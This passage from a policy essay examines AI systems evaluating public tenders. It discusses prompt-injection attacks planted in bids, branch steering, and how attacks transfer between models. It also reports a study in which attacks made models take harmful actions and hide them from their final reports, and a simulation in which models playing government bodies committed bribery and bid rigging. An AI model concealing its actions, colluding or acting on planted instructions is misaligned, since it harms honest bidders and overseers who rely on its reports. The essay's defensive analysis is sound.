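An audit office could test how much these records help by planting hidden instructions, false facts and altered scoring rules in a set of old tenders. One group of auditors would get ordinary logs, another the signed bundles, and a third the bundles and the ability to replay decisions. The office would count how many manipulations each group found and how many honest bidders it wrongly accused. Critics would expect the auditors to catch altered rules but miss most of the false facts, however good their records were. If auditors using replay found most of the false facts too, supporters could fairly claim that an AI official is easier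 to audit than a human one.

Testing whether audits deter corruption would require a separate trial, closer to Olken's. A government could tell the controllers of some randomly chosen systems that outsiders would review every change they made, and leave the other controllers with the usual small risk of a check. If firms with ties to the controllers won less often in the first group, audits would still be deterring the people who control the systems.

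## Separation of powers and checks that fail together

Dividing a decision makes bribery harder because a contractor has to win over several people, any of whom may report the offer. Supporters of AI officials hope for similar protection from several AI systems that check one another, or from one system whose parts have separate tasks. Sceptics expect such checks to fail together, because one misleading document can reach all of them and the person who signs at the end. Researchers who simulated governments made up of AI models claim that how authority is divided matters more than which model is used.

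### Why each extra official costs the briber more

Suppose each evaluator in the road tender has a 20% chance of reporting a bribe. If the contractor needs only one evaluator, the chance that the bribe goes unreported is 80%. If the contractor needs three votes out of five, it has to pay three bribes, and the chance that all three evaluators keep quiet is 0.8³, or about 51%. If the vote must be unanimous, the chance that all five keep quiet is about 33%.

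Dividing authority among officials helps less when they belong to the same network. AKSHI's tenders went through evaluation committees, yet prosecutors suspect that a criminal group had chosen the winners beforehand. An official whose approval everyone needs can also abuse that power, as the accountants in Punjab did by delaying purchases. Requiring more approvals can therefore slow procurement while giving little extra protection against corruption.

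Five copies of one model would provide almost none of this protection. All five read the same planted sentence and share the same weaknesses, and a copy that ignores the sentence will probably not report it. AI agents that can send each other requests can also approve their own by routing them through one another, which a person cannot do, according to an analysis quoted in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026).

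### The arithmetic of joint failure

Say each of two checks misses a share p of manipulated bids, and both miss the same bid in a share J of cases. The correlation between their failures, ρ, is 0 if the checks fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same bids. By definition,

ρ = (J − p²) / (p(1 − p))

and rearranging gives the rate of joint failure:

J = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each check misses 10% of manipulated bids, two independent checks both miss only 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 5.5%. The second check then catches 45% of the manipulated bids that the first missed, rather than the 90% the town expected.

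Recent measurements suggest that an error correlation of 0.5 is realistic for the best models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The three models come from different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. The correlation between a leading model and a small one that anyone can download was only about 0.07.

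Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The table applies these correlations to checks that each miss 10% of manipulated bids.

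| Two checks | ρ | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| A leading model and a small open one (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Two of ten judges built from small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 2.9% |
| Two of nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Two leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Two copies that always fail together | 1 | 10.0% |

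Adding more models soon stops helping. With n models and an average correlation of ρ, a panel contains about as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

separate judges. For Kohli's nine models this comes to 2.2, and no number of similar models could raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

Models also make shared errors in work closer to public office. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the correct models were often outvoted.

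So far, more accurate models seem to make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in a study of over 350 models. Human errors are less alike, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

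Shared errors can hurt honest bidders too. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers hiring for the same kind of job, who each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with less than 1% if the employers' rankings had been unrelated. A road contractor whose style the models rate poorly could lose in forty towns, even if the towns had bought different systems.

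### A weak model as a second check

The low correlation between leading and small models suggests an odd remedy: pair the town's best model with a worse one. When two checks have different error rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

J = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the three leading models were wrong about 8% of the time and the small ones about 34%. A small model is still a better second check on a leading model than another leading model is, because it makes different mistakes. Two leading models would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, compared with 3.6% for a leading model and a small one.

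Using the small model as a check would also create more work for people, who would have to settle each disagreement. It would contradict a correct leading model in about 30% of cases, compared with 3% for a second leading model. The extra work may be worthwhile for a few large contracts, but not for thousands of aid applications. The small model should raise objections but not vote, because on these 400 pairs a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven.

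### Attacks that carry over to other models

These correlations come from questions that nobody had manipulated. The transfer rate, the share of successful attacks on one model that also fool a second, is a more direct measure for planted instructions. It equals the joint failure formula divided by p, which is p + ρ(1 − p), so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a transfer rate of 55% when p is 10%.

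*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded least often on Claude Opus 4.5, at a rate of 0.5%. But when the researchers retested 44 of its successful attacks on the other models, they worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. *It's a TRAP!* (2025), a test of AI systems that browse the web, found the same asymmetry. Attacks that fooled GPT-5 also fooled other models 82.5% of the time on average.

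Some attacks work mainly within one family of models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested text strings optimised by computer against the small model Qwen3-4B. The strings worked on that model about half the time and on a larger Qwen model 25% to 36% of the time, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash only 2% to 8% of the time. Using a second developer's model therefore defends well against this kind of optimised text but poorly against a persuasive message that fools the strongest model.

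The bidder's best plan is to practise on the strongest model available and reuse whatever works. A second model helps a town most if it is stronger than any model the bidder could practise on, which is hard to arrange when everyone can rent the same models. None of these tests measured how often false facts that fool one model also fool another, but that rate could be even higher.

### A government made up of models

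In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) tested whether language models abuse authority themselves. The models played government institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament, under three fictional constitutions. The "communist" constitution concentrated executive power. The "socialist" one had an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a formal role for labour organisations. The "federal" one divided power among 28 institutions in separate branches.

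Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked 28,112 transcript segments for abuses. A run counted as corrupt if at least one segment contained a serious enough case of bribery, embezzlement, bid rigging or a similar offence. The table shows the percentage of corrupt runs, with averages calculated from the published figures.

| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
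| GPT-5 mini | 75 | 30 | 42 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 23 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100 | 80 | 100 | 93 |
| **Average** | 74 | 57 | 72 | |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that structure drives corruption more than the choice of model does, except where a model fails almost every time. Structure does matter more for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their average failure rates differ by 26 percentage points, while the average for the two together varies by 36 points, from 15% to 51%, depending on the constitution. But across all six models, the averages for models differ by up to 77 points and those for constitutions by about 17. Without Qwen 3.5 4B, which failed every time, the differences are 70 points for models and 21 for constitutions. On these figures, the choice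 of model should be a government's first concern.

The results offer even less support for separation of powers. The federal constitution had the most formal checks and balances, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far worse under it than under the communist one. GPT-5 mini showed the reverse pattern.

Chance could explain some of this, because each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs. Claude's 60% under the federal constitution is compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%. The constitutions also differ in many ways at once, including institutions, goals and economies. A government with 28 institutions may produce more text than one with 21, and so have more chances for a single segment to make the whole run count as corrupt. The researchers listed tests that would switch off features such as private messages one at a time, but had not run them.

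The AI judge was reasonably accurate but not precise enough to detect small differences. When people checked 200 segments, 82% of the cases it flagged were correct, and it found 74% of the cases they had identified. Political labels probably do not explain the failures, since GPT-5 mini showed a similar pattern without them.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru's data do not fit well with their further suggestion that capable models can overwhelm any structure. Among the Qwen models, severe corruption peaked at 4 billion parameters, then fell at 9 billion under two of the three constitutions. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are much more capable than these models, had the lowest averages.

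The simulation provides evidence about the danger that models with authority over one another might collude or take benefits for themselves. It cannot show whether separation of powers would stop a dishonest bidder, because nobody in it planted a misleading document.

### Other experiments in self-government

No one seems to have independently replicated the simulation, and the rival designs have produced little evidence so far. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes that AI agents write the rules, ordinary software carries them out and humans judge disputes. Rehm (2026) writes in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* that AgentCity has not reported a completed evaluation and that the elections in *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) have no binding effect on what happens next.

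In Rehm's own experiment, votes have real consequences. Five AI agents share a fishery, write laws as short computer programs and vote on them after seeing a preview of each law's effects. In the harshest version, the lake could not feed all five. The group lasted to the end without anyone starving in 2.5% of runs under majority vote and 15% under a single ruler, a difference that could be due to chance. When the models could reason at length, the figure was 27.5%. Here too, changing the models affected the outcome at least as much as changing who decides.

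A law that would expel a member passed 8% of the time when the preview named the member, but 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only later and the preview did not show it. Letting the agents read the law's full code did not eliminate the difference. This suggests that on a board with an AI member like SKAI, whoever summarizes a proposal may have more influence than several of its voters.

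### Keeping the reader away from the controls

A town can also divide powers inside one AI system. The programmer Simon Willison proposed such a design in 2023, with one model that acts but never sees untrusted text and another that reads the text but cannot act. CaMeL, a system from 2025, develops the idea. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, explains how its three parts work together:

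1. *The planner* sees only the trusted request, such as "read each bid, record the scores and notify the bidders". It writes a short program for the task before anyone opens a bid.
2. *The reader* extracts information from the bids. It has no tools, so it cannot send an email or change a record.
3. *The interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each piece of information with its source and checks the town's rules before every action.

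If a bid contains an order to email a competitor's prices to the contractor, only the part of the system that reads bids sees it, and that part cannot send email. This addresses the confused deputy problem because the part with authority never receives the attacker's words.

The protection can disappear when several such systems work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that each had their own CaMeL protection. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent fetched the data, and a second summarised it without obeying the instruction. The second agent then included the summary in its message to a third, which treated the whole message as an instruction and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels.

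Across five models, planted instructions succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The rate without CaMeL varied widely between models and was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 but zero for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this zero doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, since stronger attacks might still work.

CaMeL also made the agents less useful. In a separate set of professional tasks, it reduced the share they completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average. The loss is larger when an AI system works through a computer screen, because the plan has to cover every page that might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that a version for such systems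 kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance.

### When the reader gives a wrong answer

Separating reading from acting protects the town's email and records much better than it protects the tender score. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that planted text can still make the reader's answer wrong, and the program then uses that answer. A dishonest bidder could therefore still use planted text to influence the score.

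Suppose the planner writes, "If the bidder passed a safety audit, score the bid; otherwise reject it." A false claim in the bid that the bidder passed can get the bid scored, even though every step follows the approved program. Researchers call this branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that it worked 89.5% of the time against a plain design with a planner and a reader, only slightly less than the 94.4% against an ordinary agent.

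Their own system, COBRA, reduced the rate to zero and kept 97% of the plain design's performance on honest tasks. Before reading any untrusted text, COBRA sets what each path may do and which sources may supply important facts. If no approved source has one of those facts, it asks the user. The researchers designed both the system and the 101 test tasks, so an independent test would be more convincing.

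For the road tender, COBRA's approach would mean accepting a safety record only from the town's accident register. The municipal aid experiment lacked this check on sources. This check cannot settle whether a firm's experience deserves a six or a nine, so somebody else has to review that judgement.

### A road tender in separate hands

The table divides the road tender so that each check uses information the previous one did not supply. This arrangement is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

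| Stage | What the AI component does | What it cannot do | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Drafts the conditions and compares them with similar tenders | Publish them | An official outside the purchasing office counts how many firms could qualify |
| Reading | Copies each bidder's claims into fixed fields | Send messages or change records | Software compares the fields with public registers |
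| Scoring | Scores the parts that need judgement | Change the weights | A different model scores them too, and a person settles large differences |
| Award | None; ordinary software adds up the points | – | An officer reads the two leading bids in full |
| Acceptance | Compares the invoice with the contract | Confirm that the work is finished | An engineer measures the road |
| Payment | Prepares the payment | Choose the bank account | Software takes the account from the supplier register, and a treasury officer releases the money |

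The engineer may be the best check in the table, because a sentence in a bid can mislead two models and an officer but cannot change the thickness of the asphalt. The engineer can still take a bribe, so the town needs both checks that do not depend on the bidder's documents and several people who would all have to stay silent.

Checks that rely on the same register can fail together. If a corrupt clerk deletes an accident from the town's register, every check that consults it will approve the firm. Checks can also fail together if a single administrator can edit the planner, the reader and the scoring weights, because that person then holds powers the design was meant to separate. President Tokayev's complaint that the Kazakh fund checks its own compliance would apply equally to an agency that ran all six stages. Different people should therefore control the reading, the scoring and the payment,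 and none of them should be able to change the log.

### What an officer's signature adds

Laws and guidelines often rely on a human to catch the machine's mistakes, but officers may defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Manrique and colleagues note that judges and lawyers in several countries have pasted AI text into rulings and briefs without checking it, including references to laws and cases that do not exist. Such cases come to light because somebody noticed the error, so they don't show how often officials check properly.

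Controlled experiments are more reassuring. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so they may have been unusually wary of algorithms.

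However, an officer can distrust the machine's advice and still depend on the facts it supplies. Suppose a contractor falsely claims in its bid to have passed a safety audit, and the model repeats the claim in its summary. A sceptical officer might disagree with the proposed score and question the price and timetable, but would still accept the false claim because nothing in the summary casts doubt on it.

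If the model misses 10% of manipulated bids, and an officer who reads the originals independently also misses 10%, only 1% get past both. If the officer reads only the model's summary, the correlation between their errors may be close to 1, in which case nearly all of the 10% get through. Reading one file in five in full would reduce that only to 8.2%. Such spot checks are still worth doing because a bidder who cheats risks being caught, but they leave most individual decisions unprotected.

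Summaries can also hide an attack. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, participants had to make a model take a harmful action without revealing it in its final report. Among the attacks that made Gemini 2.5 Pro take the harmful action, about 53% also met the competition's tests for concealment, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are probably on the high side because the attackers could see the whole conversation beforehand, which a bidder normally cannot.

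The officer can't easily tell from a fluent answer that it is wrong. In the free-text part of the Colombian law test, every model scored at least 0.73 out of 1 for how directly its answers addressed the question, but none scored above 0.45 for correctness. Models that scored higher on directness tended to score lower on correctness. The models had no access to legal databases, which would probably have helped.

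An officer can therefore catch more by reading a few original documents than by reading many summaries in the same time. In a tender with four bidders, reading the two leading bids and checking the facts that separate them would catch most of what could change the award. It would miss an attack that pushed an honest firm into third place, so the officer should also look at any bid on which the two models disagree sharply.

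### Measuring which checks fail together

A public buyer could measure how strongly the failures of different checks are correlated. It would plant false facts and hidden instructions in a few hundred old bids, then have them checked by copies of one model, models from different developers, officers who read only summaries and officers who read the originals. For each pair of checks, it would record how often both missed the same bid. If models from different developers rarely missed the same bids, the supporters of AI checks would be right. Sceptics would expect the models and the officers with summaries to miss largely the same bids, and only the officers with the originals to catch them.

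Testing whether structure matters more than the model requires a different experiment. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes giving matched groups of AI agents different institutions and comparing the results. A version for public office would keep the documents and goals the same, change one rule at a time, such as who can approve a payment, and run each combination of rule and model at least a hundred times. It should include bidders who try to manipulate the agents. If Vedanta and Kumaraguru are right, the same rules would reduce corruption with every model except those that already fail almost every time.

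## Procurement rules for bids and for buying the AI system

Public buyers already have rules against rigged tenders. Supporters of AI officials expect most of these rules to also work against manipulated input, especially once software takes a firm's details from public registers instead of the firm's own papers. Critics expect dishonest firms to target whatever the rules protect less well, such as the specification, the registers or the contract for the AI system itself. That contract is a state IT purchase, as were the suspect tenders in the AKSHI case.

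### The road tender from specification to appeal

EU law protects each stage of a tender separately, mostly through the 2014 directive that also covers conflicts of interest.

Suppose the town uses a model to draft the conditions for its road tender from old tender documents and technical guides on the web. A contractor could publish a guide that presents its own asphalt mix as the normal choice for town roads, and the draft might then require that mix. The directive generally forbids specifications that favour one firm by naming a particular make or process, but this rule is less helpful when the conditions instead list properties that only one product has. Publishing the conditions protects the town better in that case, because rival firms can read them and object before they bid.

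The buyer may not read any bid before the deadline. This rule keeps officials from passing a competitor's price to a friend, but document software often indexes files as they arrive. If the town's chatbot for suppliers could search that index, a bidder might get it to reveal a competitor's price. The town should therefore keep bids encrypted until the deadline.

When evaluating bids, the buyer must apply the published criteria but has to check bidders' claims only if in doubt. A plausible claim about a safety audit can therefore go unchecked, as can a model's fluent summary of it. The town could prevent this by always checking every fact that earns the leading bid points. The directive also lets a buyer exclude a firm that tried to unduly influence the decision or that negligently supplied misleading information. These grounds for exclusion seem to fit the planted sentence much better than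 the definition of bribery does.

The buyer must then normally wait before signing the contract, for at least ten days if it notified the bidders electronically. Losing bidders get a summary of the reasons and can appeal. The town could use this standstill period to rerun the evaluation of the winning bid with any suspicious passages removed.

Manipulated input can still do harm during an appeal. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) describes 2024 amendments to Albania's procurement law that allow AI to help freeze a tender after a complaint and unfreeze it depending on the response. If a misleading document caused the software to mark the complaint as resolved, the tender could go ahead before anyone had examined the complaint.

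### Two American protests

Losing bidders in the United States have begun to challenge evaluations they believe an AI system carried out. No such challenge seems to have succeeded yet.

In *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over federal contracts, dismissed an allegation that a defence agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. Salient made the allegation after losing an order for cloud services. The agency replied that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids, and GAO treated the allegation as abandoned because Salient did not respond. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* suggests that Salient lacked the information to support the allegation. Salient would probably have lost anyway, since its bid was nearly $78 million higher than the winner's and GAO found that even top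 ratings would not have given it a substantial chance of winning.

GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) concerns a contract for support services at White Sands Missile Range. TRAX bid about $420 million, but the Army chose Southwest Range Services at about $449 million because it considered the higher bid technically superior. The Army later conceded that it had recorded a weakness in TRAX's bid by mistake. GAO called this a "harmless error", according to Tully Legal, and denied TRAX's protest in May.

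TRAX sued in late July. It claims that the weakness was a "classic AI hallucination" with invented references to its bid, and that nobody on the evaluation board had checked them, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026). The Army declined to comment.

Even without the mistaken weakness, Southwest Range would have five "significant strengths" to TRAX's one, so GAO's conclusion looks reasonable if people assigned those strengths. But TRAX also complains that the Army's records do not show whether a person or an AI tool assigned them. If a tool did and nobody checked its work, the Army's reason for paying $29.4 million more would be in doubt.

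Neither company alleges that a competitor manipulated the evaluation, but manipulation could leave similar traces. A losing bidder would likewise have to find out that the agency used AI, obtain the records and show that the error could have changed the award.

Many bidders may never learn that AI was used to evaluate their bids. David Timm, a lawyer at Burr & Forman, warned in an opinion piece for Washington Technology that few civilian agencies report AI bid evaluation as "high-impact", the category for which federal rules require minimum safeguards. The firm advises losing bidders to ask about AI use when the agency explains its decision. Requiring agencies to disclose AI use in the tender documents would be simpler.

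Federal rules require an agency to choose the winning bidder by its own independent judgement and to document that judgement. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* predicts that an agency will lose a case because it failed to document its decision properly, and this may be how the first case succeeds. A promise that officials make all final judgements will not help much if their files contain only the model's text.

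### Britain's rules on bids written with AI

Bidders use AI too, and the British government permits it. *PPN 017* (2025), a procurement note for central government, replaced PPN 02/24 for tenders that began on or after 24 February 2025. It changed the legal terminology but not the policy. Procurement Pathway's *PPN 017 (PA 2023)* still lists the 2025 note as the one for tenders under Britain's current procurement law.

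The note includes sample questions that buyers may use to ask bidders whether they used AI to write their bids and whether they checked the result for accuracy. Buyers should not score the answers. If a bidder used AI, the buyer may need extra checks, such as site visits, presentations or requests for supporting documents. The note also recommends controls to keep bidders from training AI systems on confidential tender documents. It advises buyers to expect more bids and perhaps allow more time.

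The extra checks are useful against false facts, but the town should choose what to check by how many points a claim earns, not by whether the firm discloses using AI. A firm that lies about its safety record can also lie about using AI, and so avoid the site visit that an honest firm gets for ticking "yes".

In *Did you use AI to write this tender?*, Sanchez-Graells criticised the British approach for treating different policy issues together: buying an AI system, receiving bids written with AI, and using AI to evaluate bids. PPN 017 has the same weakness. It states that AI should support decisions and that officials should not rely on it, but all its disclosure questions are for bidders rather than the buyer.

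### Five rules for the bids

A buyer could also change what bidders are allowed to submit. The table assesses five possible rules.

| Rule | What it would stop | What it would miss | Cost to honest bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms with fixed fields | Instructions, where a field accepts only a number, a date or a choice from a list | False numbers; anything in a free-text field | Less room to explain an unusual solution |
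| Facts from public registers | False certificates and figures in the bidder's papers | Claims that no register covers; wrong entries | They have to get errors in the register corrected |
| Plain text made from an image of each page | White text, metadata and doctored fonts | Visible instructions and false facts | Software may misread tables and drawings |
| A ban on hidden text | Some attempts, because bidders risk exclusion | Anything visible | Possible exclusion over a harmless leftover |
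| Disclosure of AI use | Very little | Bidders who lie | A few minutes, and perhaps extra checks |

Extracting the text of a PDF directly is not enough, because white letters then become ordinary text that the model still reads.

A ban on hidden text needs an exception because many PDFs contain invisible descriptions of pictures for blind readers. The town could allow hidden text that describes something on the page and ban hidden text that addresses the evaluator or adds claims that don't appear in the visible document.

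Fixed fields and registers would help most, because they limit how many points free text can influence. Suppose price counts for 50 points, safety for 30 and experience for 20. If ordinary software calculates the price score and takes the safety score from the accident register, the model judges only experience. A planted sentence that raises the experience score by 1.5 out of 10 then adds 3 points to the bid's total, and no sentence can add more than 20. But a town that relies too heavily on fixed fields and registers will ignore qualities that are hard to put into a form, such as a clever plan for keeping the road open during the work.

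### Albania's central purchasing model

Albania plans to rely on registers more than any of the other governments discussed here. The Albanian Government says it has moved procurement from ministries and main agencies to a Central Purchasing Operator. The operator has run about 1,000 procedures for 216 institutions in 21 months and claims to have saved €35.5 million, according to Scan TV's *OBP, 35.5 million euros in procurement savings in 21 months*. If the operator calculates savings by comparing what it paid with the price ceilings, an inflated ceiling would overstate them.

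Under the model Edi Rama presented in November 2026, AI would help with risk analysis, specifications, price ceilings and bid evaluation. Diella's virtual file on each firm, drawn from public registers, would replace the certificates bidders now submit.

The file would prevent forged certificates. It would also stop bidders from hiding instructions in certificates and local officials from demanding favours to issue them promptly. Small firms without staff for paperwork should benefit most. According to the Media and Information Agency, Rama said that small and medium-sized firms win 93% of Albanian contracts, compared with 46% in the EU. The 93% is a share of the number of contracts, not their value, so large firms could still receive much of the spending.

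The file also gives people more reason to corrupt the registers. A false register entry affects every tender the firm enters until someone corrects it, whereas a false certificate affects only one. The operator runs about 48 procedures a month. If a firm bids in one of every 20, an entry that stays wrong for six months affects about 14 tenders. A dishonest clerk could erase a firm's tax debt or invent one for its competitor, and the competitor might not understand why it keeps losing.

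Registers can contain planted instructions too. A company usually chooses its own name and may describe its business in its own words. If Diella copied that description into the virtual file, an instruction hidden there would reach the model from a trusted source. Nobody has reported such an attack in Albania, and the operator could prevent one by copying only numbers, dates and fixed categories.

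Centralised drafting carries a similar risk. A specification that favours one supplier would once have affected a single ministry, but as a template it could spread to 216 institutions. Old tenders are also a risk as training data. Brojka warns that an AI system trained on corrupt awards would repeat their preferences and make them look legitimate, and recommends removing suspect tenders. That will be difficult because the most successful schemes have gone undetected.

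The register problem is fairly cheap to remedy. Each firm should see its own file before the deadline and be able to correct it, which would expose an invented tax debt. An erased debt is harder to catch because the firm has no reason to complain. To catch this, the operator needs a permanent log of changes, a second official's approval for important changes, and an alert whenever an entry changes shortly before a tender closes. During the standstill period, competitors could also see the facts that decided the award.

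Albanian law may not yet provide for everything in the plan. Brojka's list of AI uses from the 2024 amendments covers drafting tender documents, supporting electronic purchasing and auctions, handling complaints and monitoring contracts, but not scoring the quality of bids. Shortly before Rama's presentation, the government approved a bill with further changes that might fill this gap.

### What the contract for the AI system must secure

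The 2024 amendments also do not settle how Albania will buy its AI system, who will monitor it or who will be liable for its faults. In a May 2026 paper, Brojka expected AKSHI to buy a separate system for procurement instead of using Diella. AKSHI had not answered Brojka's questions about this.

A buyer cannot count on general AI law to provide the missing rights. The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on systems it classes as high-risk, but Brojka points out that those duties might not apply to a procurement system that only does preparatory work that a person later reviews. Nearly all the systems that governments now use on public files fit that description. The buyer therefore has to secure these rights in the contract, before it depends on the supplier.

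The town should first secure access to the system and its logs. It should own the logs and receive them as the system creates them, so that the supplier cannot edit them after a complaint. An independent auditor and a losing bidder's expert who promises confidentiality should both be able to examine the system. Otherwise the supplier could refuse to answer an appeal by calling everything a trade secret. These rights must last until the deadline for appeals has passed, even if the contract ends sooner.

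The supplier should not change the model during a tender. Between tenders, an update should take effect only after the town has repeated its tests and approved the new version. The supplier should also keep the old version available until all appeals against decisions based on it are over. Companies that rent out models over the internet may refuse these terms, in which case the town would need a model it can run itself.

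Before accepting the system, the town should attack it with hidden instructions, fake official messages and false facts that the supplier has not seen. If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the town can be about 95% confident that the true success rate for attacks of that kind is below

3 / n

The town can claim a failure rate below 1% only if the system withstands 300 attacks without failing. With 100 attacks, the town could claim only a rate below 3%. The contract should set a separate limit for false facts, because a good result against planted instructions could otherwise hide a poor result against false facts. It should also set a minimum accuracy on honest bids, or the supplier could pass by making the system treat every bid as suspect.

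A town that cannot switch suppliers has little power to enforce its contract, so it needs the right to take its instructions, scoring rules, data and logs to a new supplier in a format that other systems can read. It should test this once a year by running an old tender on another supplier's model. The outgoing system should never score the bids to replace it, even if its supplier is not bidding, because the town may be replacing it for being unreliable.

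The town should also bar the supplier and its affiliates from any tender that the system judges. American conflict-of-interest rules cover firms that assess their own products or a competitor's, but the TRAX case shows how much a complainant has to prove. TRAX argued that companies affiliated with Southwest Range made the kind of equipment tested at the missile range. The Army collected sworn statements from company officers and checked them with its own staff, and GAO accepted the Army's conclusion because TRAX lacked "hard facts" to the contrary. A losing bidder would find it even harder to prove that an AI supplier's interests affected a score. A fixed ban would make that proof unnecessary, and the supplier could still bid if the town used a system unconnected to it for that tender.

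### American and European contract terms

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22 sets rules for federal agencies that buy AI, and applies to tenders issued from October 2025. It is strongest on avoiding supplier lock-in. Agencies should secure portable data and models, clear ownership rights and transparent prices. Suppliers may not train commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent, and should give notice before they add new AI features.

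A second memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It requires contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and it requires suppliers to provide basic documentation. PubKGroup notes that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has also introduced a standard AI clause.

The EU's model clauses (March 2025 version) are stronger on audits and records. They are voluntary for public buyers, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version follows the AI Act and covers risk management, documentation, logs, human oversight, security and audits. But the clauses leave intellectual property, acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so a buyer who relied on them alone would have no agreed test for rejecting a system that fails.

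A town would do best to start with the full European clauses, even if its system is not legally high-risk, and add the American terms on portability. Neither set deals specifically with software that scores bids, so the town would have to write its own tests using false facts, a ban on bids from the supplier, and a right to approve updates, because notice of an update does not give it the right to refuse.

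A good contract protects the public less if it is secret. In June 2026, Britain issued another note, PPN 025, that requires departments buying AI to consider whether a national security exemption applies, according to Stotles' *PPN 025 explained* (2026). The exemption will be justified for some purchases, but prosecutors say that AKSHI repeatedly restricted its tenders on security grounds without good reason. A government that claims such an exemption for its bid evaluator should have an independent body review the claim and still publish the supplier's name and the test results.

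### A trial run in Albania

Albania could test both sides' expectations before it uses AI in tenders. The Central Purchasing Operator could run the new system alongside its present procedure for several months without letting it affect any award. Auditors would create fictitious firms in a copy of the registers and give some of them false entries. They would then submit bids from these firms containing false claims or instructions planted for the AI. They would also slip biased conditions into some draft specifications.

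Supporters would expect the new system to catch far more forged facts than officials do now and to treat honest firms at least as well. Critics would expect it to reject forged papers but accept nearly all the false register entries and slanted conditions. The auditors should publish the results for each route separately, because a large number of easily detected forged certificates could raise the average and hide a serious weakness in the registers.

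## Who is punished and who answers for the decision

An AI official cannot go to prison, so any punishment has to fall on the people who manipulate or control it. Optimists expect existing laws on bribery, fraud and misconduct to cover these people with little change. Pessimists expect courts to punish people who clumsily hide text for the AI to read, while people who disguise their lies better succeed. They also fear that nobody will be willing to answer to the victims of a bad decision.

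### The gap in bribery law

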